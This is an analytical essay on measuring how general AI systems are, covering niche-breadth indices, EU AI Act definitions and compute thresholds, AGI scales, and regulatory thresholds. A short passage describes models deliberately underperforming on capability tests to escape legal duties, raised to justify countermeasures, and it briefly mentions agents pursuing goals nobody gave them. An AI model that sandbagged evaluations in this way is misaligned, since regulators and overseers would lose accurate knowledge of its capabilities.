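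Brown and Coyne (2017) reanalysed both studies in *Emodiversity: Robust Predictor of Outcomes or Statistical Artifact?* They questioned whether Shannon's formula suited such data, and argued that the apparent effects probably came from the statistical methods. They traced the effect in one study to a failure to add the predictors in the proper steps, and the effect in the other to suppression, in which a variable seems to predict an outcome mainly because it overlaps with another predictor. Quoidbach and colleagues replied in 2018 that their findings were robust and had been replicated.

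Suppression could easily mislead someone studying agents. Suppose that agents' breadth is uncorrelated with their success on new kinds of task, and that log length correlates 0.4 with success and, because more goals appear in longer logs, 0.6 with breadth. A regression of success on both breadth and log length then gives breadth a standardised coefficient of (0 − 0.4 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.6²), or −0.38. A researcher could conclude that breadth makes agents less successful, even though the two are uncorrelated.

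Shannon's index is designed for counts, and when it is applied to ratings, the result depends on the number at which the scale starts. If a person rates one emotion "never" and another "always", a scale from 0 to 4 gives shares of 0 and 1, or one effective emotion, while a scale from 1 to 5 gives shares of 1/6 and 5/6, or 1.6 effective emotions. Breadth calculated from a classifier's 1-to-5 ratings of an agent's interest in various goals would also depend on the scale's starting number.

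### Tests for a breadth score

Researchers could first test a score on agents whose breadth they already know. They could program one agent to divide its sessions equally among three goals and another to follow Agent A's shares. They could then give the logs to analysts who don't know which agent is which. Over many repetitions, about 95% of the analysts' 95% intervals should contain the true value. A classifier that often mislabels tasks would fail this test, because its errors would make the narrowest agents appear to pursue extra goals.

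An agent's scores should also be similar across two random halves of its sessions. Comparing separate periods is a harder test, because what users ask for changes over time. Anthropic found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, and that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. A log should therefore cover several whole weeks, and a claim about a yearly pattern needs a year of data.

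The emodiversity dispute is a reason to compare breadth with simpler measures. An analyst could predict success on new kinds of task from the length of an agent's log, its average success and the share of its largest goal, and then add breadth. If adding breadth doesn't improve predictions for agents outside the original sample, the simpler measures are enough. The analyst should also report the correlation between breadth and success without the other measures, so that readers can spot suppression.

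Ecology provides a model for the hardest test, predicting what happens in a new environment. In *Habitat niche breadth predicts invasiveness in solitary ascidians*, Granot, Shenkar and Belmaker (2017) studied sea squirts in the Red Sea, some of which have colonised the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal. They hung plates in the water to provide six habitats of equal area, combining three materials with two levels of light and current. They calculated standardised Levins scores from where the animals settled, and gave more weight to species with more precise scores.

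In the Red Sea, the colonising species scored 0.24 higher on average than the others, with a standard error of 0.06. A comparison of native and introduced species in the Mediterranean gave a similar difference, 0.25, but the standard error was larger, at 0.15, because only ten native animals had settled on the plates. Three earlier studies of other animals found that a broad diet predicts invasion, and three found that it doesn't.

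An equivalent study of agents would offer each agent the same tasks in equal numbers and calculate that agent's breadth. The agents' owners would then lift the same restriction for all of them, and the researchers would record which agents took up new kinds of goals.

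## How do existing definitions and laws decide that a system is general?

A breadth index can rank agents without defining how broad an agent must be to count as general. Lawmakers need that cut-off so that companies know whether a rule applies to their products. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) trace the legal category "general-purpose AI" to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Researchers have proposed other cut-offs, mostly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work an able person can.

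### Size, computing power and output in EU law

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many kinds of product. Models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release are exempt. The Act doesn't define generality, list the tasks or set a minimum number of them.

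The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it concerns what a model can do rather than what people use it for. This corresponds to the fundamental niche in ecology. If a shop restricts an agent to refunds and late parcels, the agent's log may show a very narrow range of tasks, but the language model inside it is still a general-purpose model. Article 3(66) separately defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that is built on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes, so the shop's agent might not qualify. Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU separates models from systems in binding law.

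The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, are more concrete. Under Recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data, for example by predicting missing words). Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. In both recitals, the evidence for a model's breadth is something easier to observe, such as its size or the types of output it can produce.

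The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) replaced the parameter count with a test of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, a model qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- its training took more than 10^23 operations
- it can generate language (as text or audio), or turn text into images or video

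Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the threshold rose from 10^22 in the draft to 10^23 in the final version, which exempts models that fall between the two.

A model can be large enough for Recital 98 but still fall below the compute threshold of 10^23 operations. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. By this estimate, a model with a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two of the Commission's examples, both large enough for Recital 98. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below the threshold. Another with only 1 billion parameters used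 6.5 × 10^23, which is above it.

Neither number measures breadth, since a developer could spend 10^23 operations training a model to do one thing. The guidelines therefore exclude models for playing chess or video games and models for simulating the weather or other physical systems. They also exclude a model that generates speech or song lyrics if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. Classifying a borderline model still requires deciding how many different tasks are enough, which the numbers were meant to settle. The guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

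A higher threshold, 10^25 operations, triggers extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It is a proxy for a model's power and applies only to models that already count as general.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended many parts of the AI Act but did not change the definition of a general-purpose model or Articles 51 to 55, which classify these models and set their developers' duties. In Article 3, it redefined "safety component" and added definitions of small and medium-sized companies. The most relevant changes concern supervision, such as making the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group.

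### Does range within one field count?

The definition leaves open whether a model that performs several tasks in a single field is general. One example is the protein model ESM3. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. It can do five tasks, all in protein biology: generate new sequences, predict structures, find sequences that would fold into a given structure, label what a protein does, and help improve a design step by step.

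*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Act doesn't specify whether this kind of range is enough. Recital 98 favours counting ESM3 as general, since even its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 99 favours excluding it, because the recital's examples suggest that lawmakers had in mind the much wider range that comes with human language. The Commission's guidelines effectively exclude ESM3 because it produces proteins instead of language, images or video. The Commission justified its choice of outputs by saying that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities".

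Qureshi and colleagues also state that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, ten times the Commission's threshold. That figure is probably wrong. The usual estimate for 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report is 6.5 × 10^21, well below the threshold. The same estimate for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, is 4.5 × 10^23, so the published figure probably belongs to that version. If so, the small version, which anyone can download, would fail the compute test as well as the language test.

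The legal disagreement over ESM3 comes from the problem of how to split categories. All of ESM3's activity would fall under scientific research on the list of 12 work domains that Stein used to sort agents' tools, so its effective number of categories would be 1. That number would be 5 on a list of the five protein tasks if its activity were spread evenly across them. The phrase "distinct tasks" doesn't specify which list to use.

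If range within a field counts towards generality, a chess program that plays games, analyses positions, composes puzzles and comments on other people's moves could also count as general. Yet the guidelines give chess models as a clear example of what is not general. One could distinguish protein design from chess by its far more varied uses, since proteins are involved in most of biology, but that would require a separate measure of a field's importance.

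Qureshi and colleagues want the Act to cover ESM3 mainly because they think it is dangerous. They judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they acknowledge that these ratings are subjective. Researchers disagree about how much such tools add to the real risk. The Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so they don't cover a narrow model, however dangerous it is.

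They suggest that the Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, or add a test to its guidelines for models that perform many tasks within one specialised field. Lawmakers could instead amend the Act so that a model's danger is enough to trigger the duties for systemic-risk models. An amendment would take longer, but it would deal with the problem more directly, because dangerous specialised models could be regulated without stretching the meaning of "general".

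### Definitions that leave out breadth

Many other governments define general-purpose AI without mentioning the ability to perform varied tasks. Schwab and colleagues collected 52 definitions from laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in 17 jurisdictions, including the EU, and found none in three others. Just over two-thirds of the definitions don't mention varied tasks. The most common feature, training on vast amounts of unlabelled data, appears in 22. Eighteen define only "generative AI", by the kind of content it produces.

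In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions, the rules cover a model based on a written description, the kind of content it produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability threshold and a power to designate particular models. Binding instruments are also the least likely to define general-purpose AI or anything similar. Of the 20 in the study, 15 impose duties without such a definition.

A definition based on output is easy to apply, because anyone can check whether a program generates images. But it would cover a program that generates only pictures of shoes and could miss a robot that does a hundred different household jobs.

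### The Joint Research Centre's framework

The most detailed proposal for measuring what the AI Act requires is a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, turn "significant generality" and "a wide range of distinct tasks" into a score. Their study is not official policy, and they leave the choice of cut-off to the authorities. The method has four steps:

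1. The evaluator decides what to test, including which tools the model may use.
2. Models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks are out. The instructions can be text, speech or a few worked examples.
3. The evaluator tests the model in four cognitive domains and finds, for each, the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. This is how ADeLe derives ability levels.
4. The evaluator combines the levels into a single result, either by averaging them or by counting how many reach a cut-off.

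The four domains are attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden and colleagues chose them from a list of 14 that also includes planning, navigation, social interaction and control of a body. They consider the four a minimum for a general-purpose model, but accept that other selections could be defensible. Much of the work that people expect from a general-purpose model doesn't require physical skills such as moving a robot arm. Leaving out planning is more questionable for agents, since an agent that can't plan will fail at many goals even if it reasons well about each step.

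These domains are abilities, whereas Article 3(63) refers to tasks. Burden and colleagues assume that consistent competence across the domains implies competence at a wide range of tasks. They also point out that what "wide range" means depends on what one counts as a task. An evaluator could count either broad domains or specific types of problem and get the same effect by adjusting the required number.

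They suggest calibrating the scale against people to make levels in different domains comparable. For example, about one person in 1,000 would succeed at level 3, and one in 100,000 at level 5. Confirming level 5 directly would take about 100,000 participants, so the top of the scale would have to be estimated by extrapolation or expert judgement. The result would also depend on who took part, because a chemistry question is much easier for chemists.

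#### Which average, and which cut-off?

An average can hide weakness in some domains. Suppose one model has a level of 4 in all four domains, and another has levels of 6, 6, 2 and 2. Both have an arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of 4. The uneven model's geometric mean (the fourth root of the four levels multiplied together) is about 3.5, and its harmonic mean (four divided by the sum of the levels' reciprocals) is 3. Both are 4 for the even model. If a model needs a mean of at least 4 to count as general, the uneven model qualifies only under the arithmetic mean.

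Burden and colleagues calculated all three means for the 15 language models that Zhou and colleagues had profiled. They used six levels per model because comprehension and reasoning each have two parts. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column gives the highest of three possible cut-offs that each reaches.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Highest of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 reached |
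|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | None |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 | None |

The kind of mean makes almost no difference, because each model's levels are fairly even. All three means give the same classification for all 15 models at every cut-off from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. The choice of cut-off has a large effect, since eight models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5.

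GPT-4o has a mean of 3.90 in Burden and colleagues' table, just below the 4.0 cut-off, although they cite it as a model that passes. They suggest that 4.0 matches people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose, but few users would have expected it to include the much smaller distilled DeepSeek model and exclude GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Llama-3.2-1B is large enough for Recital 98 but fails every cut-off that Burden and colleagues consider realistic.

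The alternative to averaging is to count the domains in which a model reaches the cut-off. If all four are required, one weak domain disqualifies the model. Burden and colleagues suggest that requiring three out of four might be fairer, since even the best models have occasional blind spots. The number required can change the outcome for models near the cut-off, so it needs as much justification as the cut-off does.

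Since o1 already scored 5.33, a cut-off of 4.0 probably no longer separates today's leading models from one another. It could still separate them from small models, which is closer to what the law needs. Burden and colleagues recommend recalibrating the cut-off periodically, but if it rises with the best models, a model could stop being "general-purpose" even though its abilities hadn't changed.

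A legal threshold also gives developers a reason to make their models score badly. A company could avoid the duties by training its model to fail some of the tests, or by keeping it just under the cut-off. Burden and colleagues therefore recommend controlling the testing conditions to prevent deliberate underperformance, and slightly rewording questions to check that the results are robust.

### Levels of AGI

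Definitions of AGI set a much higher bar than the AI Act does. A 2024 paper by Morris and colleagues, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise, defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. It classifies systems as either narrow or general, and grades performance separately:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | About that of an unskilled person |
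| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person |

Morris and colleagues class the Go program AlphaGo as a "virtuoso" narrow system. Under their definition, a "competent" AGI must match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rated the leading chatbots of the time as "emerging" AGI, a judgement that is now out of date.

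This scheme avoids the flaw of evenness indices because it counts a task only if the system performs it to a fixed standard. Its weak point is the phrase "most tasks", because whether a system meets that threshold depends on who wrote the task list and how finely they divided it, just as with goal categories.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the division into narrow and general, since generality is a matter of degree. Their own scale, from which AlphaGo got a 1 and ChatGPT-3.5 a 3, grades breadth in six steps:

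- G.0: performs no task in any domain
- G.1: masters one task, such as a single game, without being able to transfer that skill
- G.2: masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: works across several domains that require different abilities
- G.4: works across the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: can do every human cognitive task

The scale's steps are uneven: G.3 runs from two or three unlike domains to just under half of all domains, and most modern assistants probably belong in G.3 or G.4. The scale also has no fixed standard for what it means to "operate successfully" in a domain. Agent X, for example, had scores in ten domains that ran from 0.95 down to 0.05. With a pass mark of 0.50, it succeeds in five domains, which is not a majority, so it is G.3, but lowering the pass mark to 0.40 adds a sixth domain and makes it G.4.

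### A percentage of AGI

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains, based on the same theory of human abilities that influenced the Joint Research Centre's list. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, so a system scores 100% if it matches the adult in all ten.

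| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so these totals are dated, but they show how the score works. No system can score more than 10 points in a domain, so mathematical ability beyond that of an educated adult can't make up for missing memory. Below that limit, strengths in some domains offset weaknesses in others because the total is a sum.

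Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this compensation. In Fourati's view, general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. The proposed measure is based on a family of averages that includes the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means:

M(r) = (Σx^r / n)^(1/r)

Here x is the score in each domain, n is the number of domains, and r determines how far strong domains can compensate for weak ones. M is the arithmetic mean at r = 1 and the harmonic mean at r = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0. Fourati averages M over all values of r from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a single value. An agent with the same score in every domain gets that score, and unevenness lowers the result.

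The measure lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to about 7%. For comparison, we can calculate it for Agent X and Agent Y, which scores about 0.26 in nearly every domain.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Coherence measure | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The harmonic mean ranks the uniformly weak Agent Y slightly higher. The coherence measure keeps Agent X ahead but reduces its score by more than a quarter for unevenness. Because this score combines level and balance, a low score alone doesn't show whether a system is narrow or just weak.

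The kind of mean matters a great deal here, but it made almost no difference for the Joint Research Centre's 15 models because language models perform fairly evenly across the four domains in the European framework. Hendrycks and colleagues include long-term memory storage, at which GPT-5 scored zero, and a single zero makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero, however high the other nine scores are.

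This makes the coherence measure very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 had earned 1 point instead of 0 for memory storage, its total under Hendrycks and colleagues' method would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its coherence score would have doubled, from about 24% to 48%. Some of that increase is reasonable, since an agent that can remember a little is much more useful than one that can't remember anything. However, a one-point marking error on a single test could have the same effect.

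## Would a niche-breadth index make a good threshold for generality?

A threshold based on Levins' index (B) would class a system as general if it had at least some number of effective domains, such as seven out of ten. The argument for such a rule has three premises:

1. Breadth comes in degrees, so a number describes it better than the labels "narrow" and "general".
2. An effective number of domains has a plain meaning.
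3. An outside auditor can check whether a system reaches the cut-off.

The first premise is sound. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue, forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. Zhou and colleagues also say that a measure of generality could be derived from their capability profiles. But this premise supports any graded measure, including a simple count of domains, so the case for Levins' index in particular has to come from the other two premises.

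The second premise is true of activity but not of ability. If an agent's log gives a B of 3, its work is as concentrated as that of an agent that pursues three goals equally often. The shares used to calculate B are fractions of the agent's recorded tasks. For a capability profile, we have to divide each score by the sum of all the scores, and the resulting "share of total ability" isn't a fraction of anything real.

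The result also depends on the units. On the human-calibrated scale that Burden and colleagues suggest, one person in 1,000 would succeed at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 4. A model at level 3 in one domain and level 4 in another has a B of 49/25, or 1.96, close to the maximum of 2. We could also correctly record the same two abilities as 1,000 and 10,000, but B would then be 1.20, and the model would look like a specialist.

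The third premise holds only after a regulator has fixed the domains and tests. Anyone with the scores can repeat the arithmetic, but researchers disagree about how many separate abilities language models have. Zhou and colleagues cite one statistical study that found three underlying factors in models' scores and another that found one. Some abilities are also harder to measure than others. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the 95% interval for a model's success rate at level 5 averages 0.14 wide for verbal expression and 0.02 for attention. These problems affect every threshold based on ability, so they are not a reason to prefer another index.

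### Levins' index as a measure of unevenness

Let x be a system's score in each of n domains, m the mean of those scores and s their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean. The coefficient of variation (CV) is s/m. With x/Σx in place of the use shares, Levins' index becomes:

B = (Σx)² / Σx²

The scores add up to nm, and their squares add up to n(m² + s²). Therefore:

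B = n²m² / [n(m² + s²)] = n / (1 + CV²)

On a capability profile, Levins' index is the number of domains reduced by a penalty for uneven scores. Doubling every score doubles both s and m, so CV and B stay the same. This flaw made the uniformly weak Agent Y look broader than Agent X.

Computer scientists call B/n Jain's fairness index and use it to judge how fairly a system shares a resource among its users. It runs from 1/n to 1, as *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) notes. *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* describes the index as a simple transformation of the coefficient of variation that is easier to interpret. For example, a squared coefficient of variation of 9 corresponds to a fairness of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

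We can estimate B/n for 15 language models from the harmonic and arithmetic means that Burden and colleagues published. They show the individual ability levels only in charts, but in a fairly even profile the harmonic mean is close to m(1 − CV²), where m is the arithmetic mean. Dividing the harmonic mean by m therefore gives approximately 1/(1 + CV²), which is B/n.

| Model | Mean ability level | Approximate B/n |
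|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The square of the geometric mean divided by the arithmetic mean gives a second estimate, which agrees to two decimal places for o1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The approximation is rougher for Babbage-002 because its levels are less even.

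OpenAI's o1 has more than twice the mean ability of GPT-3.5 Turbo but a slightly lower B/n. Eleven of the other fourteen models have a higher B/n than o1. All the models except Babbage-002 and Davinci-002 have a B/n between 0.97 and 0.99, so a cut-off in that range would separate them by tiny differences in evenness. A lower cut-off would exclude almost no models, because even the weakest, Babbage-002, has about 4.5 effective ability levels out of the six that each mean covers.

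These estimates are probably a little high, because the method behind the ability levels can make a model's abilities look more even than they are. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a model at level 6 in formal science and level 1 in natural science. The model fails a question that demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, because its natural science is too weak. The method counts this as a failure in formal science and leaves the question out of the natural-science score, which makes the model's strongest ability look weaker than it is.

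The same analysis of 21 models found that abilities were rising in all ten groups it examined, at a roughly steady rate in every group except perhaps attention. The trend in each group had passed level 5, the highest level the questions cover, so scores above that are extrapolations. If abilities keep rising, B will become even less informative. For example, two abilities at levels 1 and 3 have a B/n of 0.80, while two at levels 5 and 7 have a B/n of 0.97, although the gap is two levels in both cases.

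### How improvement can lower the index

Suppose that a system improves in one domain, where its score is y, and stays the same in all the others. The rate at which B changes is:

dB/dy = 2Σx × (Σx² − yΣx) / (Σx²)²

Everything outside the first bracket is positive, so that bracket determines the sign. B rises if y is below Σx²/Σx and falls if y is above it. This turning point equals m(1 + CV²), which is only slightly above the mean when the profile is fairly even.

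The turning point is also an average of the scores, with each score weighted by its own size, so it can't be higher than the best score. If the non-zero scores differ, the best score is above the turning point, and improving that domain always lowers B. B keeps falling as the score rises, and approaches 1 if the score can grow without limit. If all the scores are equal, B is already at its maximum, and improving any single domain lowers it.

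For Agent X, whose ten scores run from 0.95 down to 0.05, the turning point is 3.505/5.00, or 0.70. Its three best scores, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, are above this point. If its provider raised all three to 1.00, B would fall from 7.13 to 6.89. Under a rule requiring seven effective domains, Agent X would no longer count as general, even though it had not become worse in any domain. If the provider instead weakened the agent so that those three scores fell to 0.70, B would rise to 7.55.

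This behaviour makes sense for the problem Jain's index was designed for. When users share a fixed amount of network capacity, extra capacity for the best-served user leaves less for everyone else, so the index should fall. An agent's abilities don't come out of a fixed total, so it can get better at law without getting worse at translation.

It also opens a loophole, because a provider could drop below the cut-off by improving its product. Controls against deliberate underperformance in tests would not catch this. Burden and colleagues recommend such controls, as do Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) in a companion study on identifying the most capable models.

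### Three repairs

One repair is to count the domains in which a system reaches a fixed score. Another is to require both a minimum mean and a minimum B, and a third is to use the geometric mean of the scores. The table applies all three to Agent X, to the version with three perfected domains, and to Agent Y.

| Measure | Agent X | Agent X, improved | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levins' index | 7.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
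| Domains with a score of at least 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean of at least 0.40 and B of at least 7 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Geometric mean | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Counting the domains in which an agent clears the bar solves both problems. Agent Y gets no credit for being evenly weak, and no improvement can lower the count. But the count depends only on whether each score clears the bar, so an agent that scores 0.49 in all ten domains covers none of them, while one that scores 0.51 covers all ten. Publishing the count at several bars would reveal such near misses.

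A provider could still avoid the threshold by lowering its agent's score in one domain to below the bar. If the law required five domains, Agent X would have to fail 11 more tasks in every 100 in its fifth-best domain, where it now scores 0.60. Users who relied on it in that domain would probably notice.

**Requiring both a minimum mean and a minimum B** excludes Agent Y but keeps the flaw of Levins' index, which is that B can fall when a score rises. The improved Agent X fails because its B is below 7, even though its mean rose from 0.50 to 0.54. An evaluator could reduce the problem by treating every score above 0.50 as 0.50 before calculating B. Both versions of Agent X would then have a B of 8.1. But raising a score that lies between the turning point and the cap could still lower B, and the evaluator would have to justify the minimum mean, the minimum B and the cap.

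**The geometric mean** rises with every improvement, as long as no score is zero, but it doesn't show whether a system is broad. An agent that scored 0.36 in every domain would have the same geometric mean as Agent X, but at a bar of 0.50 it would cover no domains, while Agent X covers five. The geometric mean also weights the worst domain heavily. Raising Agent X's lowest score from 0.05 to 0.15 would lift its geometric mean to 0.40, more than perfecting its three best domains would.

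That sensitivity makes the geometric mean the easiest of the three to game. Agent X succeeds at only 5% of tasks in its worst domain, so its provider could disable that ability with almost no effect on users, and the geometric mean would fall to zero. A rule that requires every domain to reach the bar has a similar weakness. A rule that requires only five of the ten domains to reach it does not, because a provider can escape it only by giving up an ability that works.

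Counting the domains in which a system performs above a fixed bar is therefore the best basis for a legal threshold among these options. Levins' index can still describe how evenly a system's adequate abilities are spread, but it shouldn't be the test of whether the system is general.

### A threshold on the goals an agent pursues

All of these thresholds are based on ability, so they can't distinguish between agents with the same abilities that do different work. A shop's refund agent might run on the same model as an agent that handles payroll, contracts and code for a large company. A threshold based on activity logs would separate them. It could also identify an agent that has begun to pursue goals nobody gave it, which an ability test would not show.

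A niche-breadth threshold would suit duties on companies that deploy agents, such as monitoring the agents or limiting their access. It would not fit the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, which applies regardless of how a company markets the model.

A threshold based on niche breadth is difficult to use because an agent's activity changes easily. Suppose a rule classed agents as general if they had at least two effective goals. Agent A, the office assistant for which software makes up 70% of tasks, has a B of 1.91 and would fall just below the cut-off. The table shows how four ordinary changes would alter B without changing the underlying model.

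| Change | B of Agent A |
|---|---|
| None | 1.91 |
| Of every 100 requests, 10 shift from software to email | 2.30 |
| The owner withdraws its access to code | 2.63 |
| The owner adds a bookkeeping tool, which takes up a fifth of its work | 2.66 |
| The owner schedules 100 automatic software checks for every 100 ordinary tasks | 1.37 |

The first change comes entirely from users. The second is perverse, because removing a permission makes the agent count as general when its remaining work is spread more evenly without the dominant goal. The last change makes the rule easy to avoid, since an owner could fill the log with trivial tasks of one kind while the agent carried on with everything else. Sampling error is another problem, because Agent A's 95% interval after 100 sessions (about 1.5 to 2.3) includes the cut-off.

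Counting goals also works better than a niche-breadth index as a threshold. A rule could count the categories in which an agent completed at least 20 tasks in three months. If Agent A handled 1,000 tasks in that time, its count would be four, because only 10 of the tasks would be translations. Adding automatic software checks would not lower the count, and withdrawing access to code could not raise it. User demand would still affect the result, and a company could stay below the threshold by dividing the work among several narrow agents, unless the rule combined their logs.

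Tools affect ability thresholds as well. Burden and colleagues point out that web search gives a model information it lacks and that a calculator can make up for weak arithmetic. But a regulator can specify which tools a model may use in a test, not what users will ask for next month. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when changes like these turn one agent into a different agent, and suggest reassessing agents regularly in each deployment. A threshold on pursued goals would depend on such reassessments, because last year's log may come from an agent with different tools, permissions and users.

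### Does breadth track risk?

Attaching legal duties to generality makes most sense if broader systems are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that specialised systems are safer, drawing on machine learning, computer security, social science and the study of cultural evolution. They criticise the AI Act for restricting some specialised systems more than general ones, which they compare to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on eyes.

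Two of the risks they describe come from having one system do many things. Training a system on data from many sources makes it easier to combine details that identify a person, and gives malicious users more opportunities to corrupt what it learns. Closely connected services can also fail together. They cite the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud, which they say may have endangered even customers who used only some of its services.

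Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider specialised agents "unlikely to generate systemic effects across multiple sectors". A general agent could carry a fault from one sector to another, or behave unexpectedly in an untested setting. It could also replace workers in more occupations.

The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks. The law stops general practitioners from operating on eyes because they lack the skill, but a general AI system may be better at a specialised job than a system built for it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge a statistical reason for this, Stein's paradox. When someone estimates three or more unrelated quantities, combining the data can give a lower total error than estimating each separately. They reply that the combined method may need much more computing power, and that the result assumes all the data are safe to learn from.

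A narrow system can also do great harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's efficacy from 0 to 5 by how much it can change its environment and whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly on the physical world. They treat efficacy as a rough guide to risk. Their grades for four systems show how much efficacy and generality can differ.

| System | Generality | Efficacy | Autonomy |
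|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The Waymo car is narrower than either chatbot but has the highest efficacy, because it moves through real traffic and can't undo a collision. The top grade for efficacy includes systems that control critical infrastructure. A program that only ran a power grid would have one effective goal but could cut off electricity to millions of people. The protein model ESM3, which the Commission's guidelines effectively exclude from the general-purpose category, raises the same concern in biology.

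Levins' index, B, can even fall as a model becomes more dangerous. Suppose a model that was already strong at finding security flaws in software became much better at it and didn't change otherwise. Its B would fall because its abilities would be less even. The AI Act imposes its systemic-risk duties only on models that count as general, so a cut-off based on B could free a provider from those duties just as the danger increased. The method that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose for identifying high-impact models measures how capable a model is, not how even its abilities are. It combines weighted scores from several benchmarks and compares the result with a threshold based on a reference model. They recommend updating the method every six months.

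In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation. The same model can write children's stories, where the concern is unsuitable content; draft legal documents, where it is invented facts and confidential information; and help programmers, where it is security flaws. Rules for the whole model have to leave out these details and rely on features such as size and computing power, which are poor guides to any particular harm. Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and their effects instead. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would face the same rules against discrimination whether it ran on a general or a narrow model.

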